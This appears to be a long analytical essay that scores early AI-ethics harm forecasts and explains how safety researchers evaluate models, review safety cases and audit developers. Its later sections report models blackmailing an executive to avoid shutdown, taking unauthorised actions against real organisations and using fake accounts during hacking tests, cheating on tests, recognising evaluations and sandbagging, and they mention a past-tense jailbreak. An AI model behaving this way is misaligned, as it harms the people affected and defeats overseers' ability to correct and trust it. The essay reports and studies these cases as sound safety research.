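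Training data leakage was also a known problem. Bender and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models were more vulnerable. Weidinger and colleagues added the case of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

Later products had the same weakness. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data word for word. The forecast was right about the mechanism, but extracting a passage does not in itself harm anyone, and neither group estimated how many people such leaks would hurt.

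The forecasts about energy were right about the direction, but one of the best-known figures was far too high. Bender and colleagues repeated an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues recalculated the search's emissions as 3.2 tonnes, which made the first estimate 88 times too high.

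Both groups also thought that running models might eventually use more energy than training them. Use has grown. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use more than twice as much by 2030. These figures include ordinary computing, so they are only an upper limit on the electricity AI uses in data centres.

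Bender and colleagues also predicted that people in the Maldives would suffer from climate change while companies built models for English speakers. The injustice may be real, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular model, so this part of the forecast cannot be checked separately.

### Harms that were still ahead

Fraud is the taxonomy's clearest successful prediction. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues described how models could write personalised scam messages, keep up a conversation with a victim, or imitate a relative after training on that person's messages. They had no examples of criminals using language models this way and labelled the risk "anticipated".

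By 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes were. Scams and impersonation were also the largest group in Atherton's quarterly list of incidents. The taxonomy therefore correctly predicted the crime and the method, but it did not predict the scale.

Bengio and colleagues also found many documented cases but little data on prevalence for AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Neither group had predicted these images. Weidinger and colleagues had covered only language and noted that models combining text with images would need a separate assessment. This was a reasonable way to keep a long list manageable, but it left a deeply personal harm out of the 21 risks, so they were an incomplete guide to the coming years.

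The omission of hidden labour is stranger, because companies were already hiring large numbers of workers to label data and remove disturbing material. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned these workers and cited research on them, but did not cover them because the paper was about running models, not training them. In 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI's contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to help ChatGPT avoid producing such text.

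The taxonomy did come close to this in its discussion of jobs. Weidinger and colleagues worried that AI would create a few highly paid technical jobs and many badly paid ones, such as moderating the content of a language model application. This is a useful description of the later pattern, but it gives no numbers to check.

Both groups saw the danger of emotional reliance, but Weidinger and colleagues were more specific. In their 2021 report, they imagined an anxious user asking a chatbot for therapy and the chatbot replying that it was a qualified practitioner. They expected people to believe that such systems had empathy, confide in them and trust them too much. They also noted that users can respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is software.

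The lawsuits over suicides and the Reddit posts mourning withdrawn chatbots make this prediction look prescient, although no court has yet decided what role the chatbots played in those deaths. The idea was not new, because in the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had seen people confide in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. The taxonomy mentioned disappointment when a chatbot could not do what a user wanted, but not grief when a company replaced a chatbot that had suited the user.

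Bender and colleagues warned that systems built to imitate people convincingly could cause "extreme harms". Their warning covers these cases, but it was general enough to have covered many others.

### Do language models only recombine words?

*Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender and colleagues, is best known for its claim that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. The paper's forecasts of harm do not depend on this claim. A scam can work whether or not the model that wrote it understands the text, and a model that understood language perfectly could still be prejudiced.

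"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave two arguments that language models do not understand language. The experimental argument was that some models that did well on tests of understanding did worse after researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. The theoretical argument was that language pairs words with meanings, but the training data contained only the words, so a model had no way to learn the meanings. The paper added that readers supply the missing meaning themselves because people naturally look for an intention behind any text.

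"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating words. It also suggested that research on larger models might be leading the field "down the garden path", away from progress on understanding language.

The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are a hard test of this view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Clues in the questions could still explain a high score, as Bender and colleagues had warned, but a model could not get a proof of something nobody knew from a leaked answer.

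In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so the number of steps to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power 2.25. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) notes that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A system that only repeated common opinion would have been more likely to produce an argument for 2.

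Mathematicians can also write such a result in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The proof's validity then doesn't depend on a reader generously finding sense in the text, so "haphazardly" is the wrong word for how the model produces it.

A defender of Bender and colleagues could reasonably reply that a formal proof is a string of symbols that follows fixed rules, so producing one may be the kind of task a system can do without meaning. The proofs also build on human work. Outside experts accepted OpenAI's October proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

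This reply can save the philosophical claim about meaning, but if manipulating symbols is enough to settle questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades, a model's lack of meaning is a very poor guide to what it will be unable to do. The argument also concerned systems that learn only by predicting text. OpenAI says it also trained GPT-6 Astra with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so the argument may not apply to it without changes. The claim has done badly as a forecast that larger language models would be a dead end for research.

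### Agents, hacking and automated research

Neither group predicted AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Current models do much of their work this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises those models' ability to use computers, along with their coding and cybersecurity skills.

Weidinger and colleagues explicitly excluded risks from capabilities that they expected to be several years away, and referred readers to the AI safety literature for some of them. They were right about the timing, but because they left these risks out, their taxonomy does not count as a prediction of agents.

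The predictions about hacking were more accurate. They were that coding tools would produce simple working programs with less and less human help, and that criminals would use those tools to write malware. Bengio and colleagues now report, based on AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks.

This level of ability would have surprised most readers in 2021. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model. It scored only 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym, so it still could not do many tasks. The 2021 report described software that helps a person write an attack, not software that carries one out.

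The development that both groups most clearly failed to predict is AI-run research. They discussed how researchers should study language models but did not consider that the models might do the research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on tests for "AI self-improvement", the ability to help build better AI. Bender and colleagues would have had little reason to propose such a test, because they thought the models did not understand language at all.

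### Warnings that came to less, or that nobody can measure

Bender and colleagues feared that models would preserve the attitudes of the period when their training text was written. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain fully and often enough to keep up with changes in language. Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September and was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. A new release need not be a full retraining, and it can carry over old prejudices, but the risk of society being stuck for years with one outdated model looks smaller than it did in 2021.

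They also warned that extremists could fill message boards with invented sympathisers, so that potential recruits would feel surrounded by people who agreed. This is possible, and political influence operations were the second-largest group in Atherton's list. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people as effectively as human writing did. But these experiments do not measure how many people real campaigns have persuaded or recruited. To find out, researchers would need to know what recruits had read and whether they would have joined anyway.

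The forecast about employment was sensible in 2021, but it is also difficult to score, in this case because almost any later result would fit one of the two futures it described. Weidinger and colleagues described one future in which workers gain skills and higher wages, and another in which they lose their jobs or end up checking a machine's mistakes. They thought mass unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term.

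### What a fair score would need

When a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, even very rare harms will happen to someone. If it had a one in ten million chance of seriously harming each user in a given week, it would harm about 70 people every week. A prediction that a harm will occur at least once is therefore very likely to come true. Neither group tried to predict how often harms would occur, which is much harder.

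Forecasters who give probabilities can be scored with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher had given each of ten harms a 90% chance. The score would be 0.17 if eight of them occurred, but 0.57 if only three did. Someone who gave every harm a 50% chance would score 0.25 whatever happened. Weidinger and colleagues gave no probabilities or dates, so their "anticipated" label cannot be scored this way.

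They might fairly answer that their taxonomy was meant to map risks, not predict which ones would occur. Other researchers have used it that way. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from it because it was highly cited and covered categories common to other lists, which shows that it was influential but not that it was accurate. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls such taxonomies invaluable for mapping harms but "too broad for individual risk assessments", since a false statement that is dangerous in political news may be harmless in fiction.

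Any score for the ethics literature's predictions should be compared with other forecasts from 2021, because progress was hard to predict that year and paid forecasters also badly underestimated the models. In August 2021, the AI safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, by June 2022. The best model actually solved about 50%.

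Daniel Kokotajlo predicted agents better than either ethics text did. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, also from August 2021, he imagined assistants that would combine a language model's knowledge with the ability to act. He also expected rival propaganda systems to divide up much of the internet, which so far looks exaggerated.

It would be unfair to choose Kokotajlo to represent AI safety just because his essay is remembered for its successes. A proper comparison would require selecting texts by a rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the most-cited ones from each field in each year, and hiding their origin from the scorers. It would also require deciding which field the taxonomy belongs to, since Zac Kenton co-wrote it and was also the lead author of a 2021 paper that it cites as safety research.

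Some forecasts might look wrong because they led a developer to prevent the harm, a problem that impact assessments share. To count such a forecast as a success, a scorer would need evidence that the developer acted because of it.

### How Bender and Gebru responded

Bender stood by the paper and presented it again in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna still described chatbots as machines for producing synthetic text. The book predates the 2026 proofs, so it does not address the objection based on them.

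In March 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models cited *Stochastic Parrots* as support. Bender, Gebru and their two listed co-authors objected in a joint statement, saying the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Their list of present harms began with the exploitation of workers, which their 2021 paper had not discussed.

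Gebru has since argued more broadly against the goal of general-purpose AI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for. They prefer narrower systems with stated uses. The taxonomies give this some support, because the risks that Weidinger and colleagues described most concretely were tied to a particular use, such as fraud or therapy.

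In a commentary that OODA Loop reposted, Bender also objects to calling the divide between AI ethics and AI safety a "schism", because the word implies that they were once a single field, and she says they never were. In her view, one group is frightened by fantasies of all-powerful machines, while the other studies harm that people are doing with automation now. Her account does not fit well with the taxonomy, which researchers from both fields worked on together. "Fantasies" is also harder to defend now that AI systems can hack computers and prove new theorems, though neither ability shows that a machine will turn against people.

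## How AI safety research gathers evidence of harms that have not happened

A model's ability to hack computers is not itself a harm, so safety researchers argue in stages from the ability to the harm it could cause. They begin with a threat model, which lists the steps that would lead to the harm. They then choose a threshold, the level of ability that would make one of those steps possible, and run a capability evaluation to see whether a model has reached it. Finally, they write a safety case, an argument based on the test results and the safeguards around the model that the remaining risk is acceptable.

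Developers mostly set the thresholds themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a plan for managing the risks of more capable models, and note that most such efforts are voluntary.

### From a criminal to a power cut

Suppose the harm is a power cut caused by criminals who use a model to help them break into an electricity company's network. The threat model might be that many criminals would like to do this but few have the skill. The threshold would then be the ability to carry out a whole break-in with little expert help.

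Evaluators can test for that ability by building a simulated network, hiding a piece of data in it and asking the model to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such exercises. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. A result such as 40 retrievals in 100 attempts is a measurement that anyone with the same model and network can check, but most of the other links depend on judgement.

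| Link in the argument | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Criminals will try to use the model this way | Judged, partly from past attacks |
| Lack of skill is what stops them now | Judged |
| The model can supply the skill | Measured on a simulated network |
| Real networks are as weak as the simulated one | Judged |
| Safeguards keep most criminals from getting help | Partly measured, by people hired to test them |
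| A break-in would cut the power | Judged, from engineering knowledge |

Say that 100 criminal groups try each year. Experts think that between 1% and 10% of them would get help despite the safeguards, and that between 5% and 50% of real networks are as weak as the simulated one. With the measured success rate of 40%, the expected number of break-ins a year is somewhere between

100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and 100 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.4 = 2.

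The low figure means one break-in every 50 years, and the high one means two every year. Evaluators could run the test a thousand more times and measure the 40% to one decimal place, but that would not narrow the range much.

If a model succeeds in the test, that is good evidence that it has the ability, at least under test conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time. Developers have sometimes treated inconclusive results as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By contrast, an auditor of hiring software normally has to find a disparity before anyone asks the employer to act.

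Researchers need to check even a model's successes on tests, because models sometimes cheat. AISI searched its test records for cheating and treats the number of cases it found as a minimum. A configuration mistake had made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model taking it tried so persistently to reach AISI's own systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

### A safety case in eight claims

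Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long safety case about misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer or a reasonable person would object to. The company divides the problem into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. The total risk is the sum over these three kinds:

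risk = Σ (P × H × U),

where P is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about the risk from its models, using words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The first is that the models are probably not good at acting covertly. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment would probably have been noticed already, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. The evidence includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments and its tests of the current models. Anthropic thinks the claims support a rating of "very low" risk, but chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

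In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the rating for current models but not with much of the reasoning. He says the formula is true by definition but that nobody knows how to measure its terms. The terms are also connected, because U is likely to be high if Anthropic is wrong about P. Anthropic claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that it has not detected. Mowshowitz replies that such misalignment would already have escaped the company's checks, so there would be less reason to trust the safeguards. The company acknowledges that several of its other claims fail if the first one is false.

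Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that undermines safety research and one that runs outside the company's control. Having answers to those eight is weak evidence that the company could handle a danger it had not considered. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that hacking is not one of the report's three main threat models.

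Anthropic also changed two thresholds in its safety policy, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the revised weapons threshold depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. A narrower definition is easier to test, but it could miss other ways a model could help develop such weapons. An AI developer can also rewrite its own threshold as its models get close to it, which an employer accused of discrimination could not do with the four-fifths rule.

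### Models made to misbehave

A safety case usually relies on the developer's ability to detect misalignment. To test detection methods, researchers train a model to have a fault and check whether someone else can find it. They know the right answer in advance, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their labelled photographs.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only question the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. One experiment with four teams proves little about access in general, but it supports auditors who say that testing a system from outside is not enough.

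In December 2025, AISI published a similar exercise that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic supports one of its eight claims with experiments that use deliberately bad training.

Experiments with planted faults show whether a method can find a particular fault, but not how often that fault would arise by itself. A fault that arose during ordinary training might also be harder to find. Hiring audits that use fictitious résumés have the same limits.

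Other researchers test unmodified models in fictional scenarios. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models from several companies an email account at a fictional firm. Each model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Models from all the leading developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

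The test shows that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it. But the researchers had arranged the emails so that the model had a motive, a secret to use and few other options. They knew of no such case in real use at the time. The blackmail rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would behave this way.

### Tests that affected real people

To make a hacking test realistic, evaluators may give a model the tools that a real attacker would have. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model's tools included internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to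 approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) had announced live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and the resumption of most testing.

Unlike the entries in an incident database, these nine cases come from a known number of runs, 43, which gives a rate of 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate does not apply to ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards on and mostly ask for help with other things.

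Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests for the company. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 records and a fourth in a batch that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

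A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a factual mistake, which is different from knowingly doing harm. This explanation fits AISI's test less well, because the evaluators there had deliberately turned on internet access. Mowshowitz instead argues from the cases in Anthropic's tests that the safety case relies partly on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave, but Anthropic noticed these incidents only when it went back to look.

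### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments since the first, a trial run in October 2025. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August 2026 safety case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect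 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their reason for judging the risk low matters more than the judgment itself. If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the assurance weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July, and by November the company had a new one, Claude Mythos 5.2. Quoting only the words "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but quite misleading, much like the summaries that said pymetrics had met a legal standard.

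METR had doubted the argument before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February 2026 report, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made only small changes after seeing the company's comments.

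METR had far more access to Anthropic's data for a second review, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

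The public got one review that drew on little evidence but had nothing removed, and another that drew on a lot of evidence, though most of the best evidence is secret. Anthropic may have a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, whereas anyone could recheck ProPublica's data and find its mistake.

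On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A developer can therefore decide that a threshold has been met on the basis of a forecast.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally.

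### When a model suspects a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.2.

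A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may believe it and behave no differently, so the 96% is not the share of results that are wrong. But it leaves very few cases in which evaluators can be reasonably sure the model was not thinking about being tested.

If evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, provided the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only the other 40 runs count as evidence. Its rate of bad behaviour when it does not suspect a test could then be as high as 7%.

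The blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that suspicion can matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If a model with those rates suspected a test 96% of the time, the overall rate would be

0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55% = 8.4%,

far below the 55% that someone might see in a real situation of the same kind. The researchers did not assign the model's beliefs at random, though. Something else about the runs in which it called the situation real may have made blackmail more likely.

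Whether models can recognise a test now affects how people interpret real results. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may be better trained or better at recognising tests, and the scores alone don't show which. In March, METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly over test awareness.

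Auditors of hiring software have faced a milder form of this problem, which Vohra and Ravikiran mostly avoided by disguising their test. Safety evaluators have more trouble disguising their tests, because situations that tempt a model to do something catastrophic are rare in ordinary work and tend to look staged.

Capability evaluations are less exposed to the problem. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can break into such a network, whether or not it identified the exercise as a test. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model could have failed deliberately. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) summarises AISI's findings up to December 2025. As of that date, models could sometimes fail deliberately when told to, but there was no evidence of models trying it unprompted.

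Developers can also monitor a model's behavior after release, which avoids some of the artificiality of a test. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Audits of AI developers

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed bringing third-party audits into AI safety. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify what the leading developers say about safety and security. The large group of researchers who wrote the paper included people from METR and other organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, as well as Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database and Rishi Bommasani, who led the study of pymetrics's job applicants.

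The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues check this list against 300 logged incidents. AI ethics researchers would recognise this method, which guards against listing only imagined disasters.

The check can show only that the categories cover harms people have reported, not harms that have never occurred or that the incident records omit. None of the four headings mentions discrimination, the main subject of audits in AI ethics, although some of it could count as unintended behaviour.

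An ethics audit usually concerns one product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety and the models it uses only internally. Customers cannot test those models, so the auditor would need the company's cooperation, as the Northeastern team did at pymetrics.

They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced models. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, would give auditors more confidential information and let them rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

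Several of the proposals address complaints about hiring audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and a separate body would supervise them. Each finding would include its assumptions and expire automatically when one stopped being true, possibly within days or weeks. New York, by contrast, accepts a bias audit for a year.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the idea. The proposal also predates disclosures by Anthropic and AISI, between July and September 2026, that models had acted against real organisations during hacking tests. An auditor testing a dangerous model must be able to contain it, and the AISI incident shows that even a specialised government body can fail to do so.

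### Which concerns have come true

Some of what safety researchers warned about has now happened, usually in a milder form than the one that worries them most.

| Concern | What people have observed | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI help | Criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks | That AI will make a catastrophic attack likely |
| AI agents acting against instructions or outside their task | Unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests | How often this happens in ordinary use, and whether it reflects lasting aims |
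| Models recognising tests | Frequent mention of the possibility by recent models | How much worse they behave when they suspect nothing |
| Deliberate underperformance | Models doing it when told to | That models will do it for reasons of their own |
| Biological weapons | Attempts at misuse that a developer says it blocked | That a model's help would be enough for a successful attack |
| Permanent loss of human control | No instance | The whole chain of events |

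The evidence in the middle column varies in quality. Much of the evidence on hacking comes from security reports by AI companies, which can see how people misuse their products but choose what to publish. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons. A blocked attempt shows that someone may have intended such misuse, but not that the attempt would have worked.

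The unauthorised actions during tests are the best documented, because the evaluators kept complete records. They also come closest to what safety researchers mean by misalignment, and they refute the objection that AI systems act harmfully against their operators' wishes only in theory. But these incidents are still far from a permanent loss of control, which would require a model to keep the same harmful aim across many situations, hide it from people looking for it, and overcome their attempts to stop it. Researchers can test for each of these separately in current models, but they still have to judge whether a future model will combine them.

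## What past harms and threat models can show about future systems

A city that wants to buy next year's face recognition software can look up the wrongful arrests that followed matches made by older software, but it needs to know whether the new product will lead to more. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model with a new ability has the same problem and less history. In both cases, someone has to argue that the situation the evidence came from is like the new one in the ways that matter.

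### When an audit result carries over

An audit result describes one system used for one purpose on one group of people. Some causes of harm last much longer than others, and the result is a good guide to another system only if the same cause is still present and the purpose and people are similar.

The racial bias found in a health-care algorithm in 2019 arose because the algorithm predicted cost instead of medical need, and that cause is likely to persist. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating a certain illness costs $10,000 a year for each white patient and $8,000 for each Black patient, and that a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. A predictor that was often wrong by several thousand dollars would admit some patients from each group, while a perfect one would admit all the white patients and none of the Black patients. Better technology can therefore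 make the bias worse, so the 2019 finding is a reason to suspect any later system that rations care by predicted spending, however advanced it is.

A thin training set is easier to fix. In Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that one contributed to commercial gender classifiers' errors on darker-skinned women. The exact cause is uncertain, but Microsoft had removed most of its errors on this group 15 months later, so the old error rate would have been badly wrong for the new product. The general warning that a product will probably do worse on people who are rare in its training data has lasted better than the number. Some gaps in the data are also hard to fill. A company can collect more photographs fairly quickly, but it can't easily get the medical records of people who seldom see a doctor.

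Many audits never establish the cause of the behavior they find. In the résumé experiments, for example, researchers can only guess why a name changed a model's ratings. Without a known cause, the main reason to expect the next model to behave like the last one is that the two are related, and audit results can be out of date within months.

Case histories sometimes apply to future systems better than error rates do, because an institution caused part of the harm. A better risk score would not have changed the Dutch tax authority's repayment rule, and a police department that buys better face recognition software still has the same detectives using it.

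Changing a system's purpose can also invalidate an audit's findings in ways that standard tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models. A company that turned an audited office assistant into a companion could not assume that the audit's findings still applied.

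### What a clean record allows

If a system causes harm with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% standard, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

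*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of uses to get an expected number of failures. A rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. That figure is the upper limit the tests allow, and the true number could be zero. Testers would need a million tests without a failure to lower the limit to three failures in a million uses. The count also depends on the definition of failure. The study's narrowest definition covers only harmful answers, while its broadest also includes gibberish and answers to prompts the model should have refused.

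A short record without failures is especially weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. For nine trials, the exact formula gives a ceiling of 28% on the failure rate, so the flights alone could not rule out losing more than one launch in four, and a specific warning about how a launch might fail was stronger evidence than the count.

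The formula also requires independent tests. If a tester runs ten prompts 100 times each and gets 1,000 clean answers, they still know little about how the model would respond to an eleventh prompt. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. A tester who used only present-tense prompts could miss this, no matter how many tests they ran.

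The number of tests can be hard to work out from developers' reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. Neither count can simply be used as the sample size. A bare "0%" is even harder to interpret, since it may be a small number rounded down. The paper looked at only one claim per developer, so it does not show how common these problems are.

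A clean test result is almost no evidence that a system is free of a very rare harm. If a harm occurs once in a million uses and evaluators can run 10,000 tests, they will see no harm 99% of the time. They would also see none if the harm never occurred, so the result hardly helps them tell the two cases apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this, which holds however varied the prompts are. Combining several kinds of test may not help either if the model detects that it is being tested and switches to a single cautious way of behaving, because every test then measures the same switch.

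Evaluators can use an estimate by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing to judge how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. If, hypothetically, 1,000 tests produced 20 kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next test would produce a new kind would be about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a method for calculating an upper limit on this chance, so testers can continue until the limit falls below a level they have chosen.

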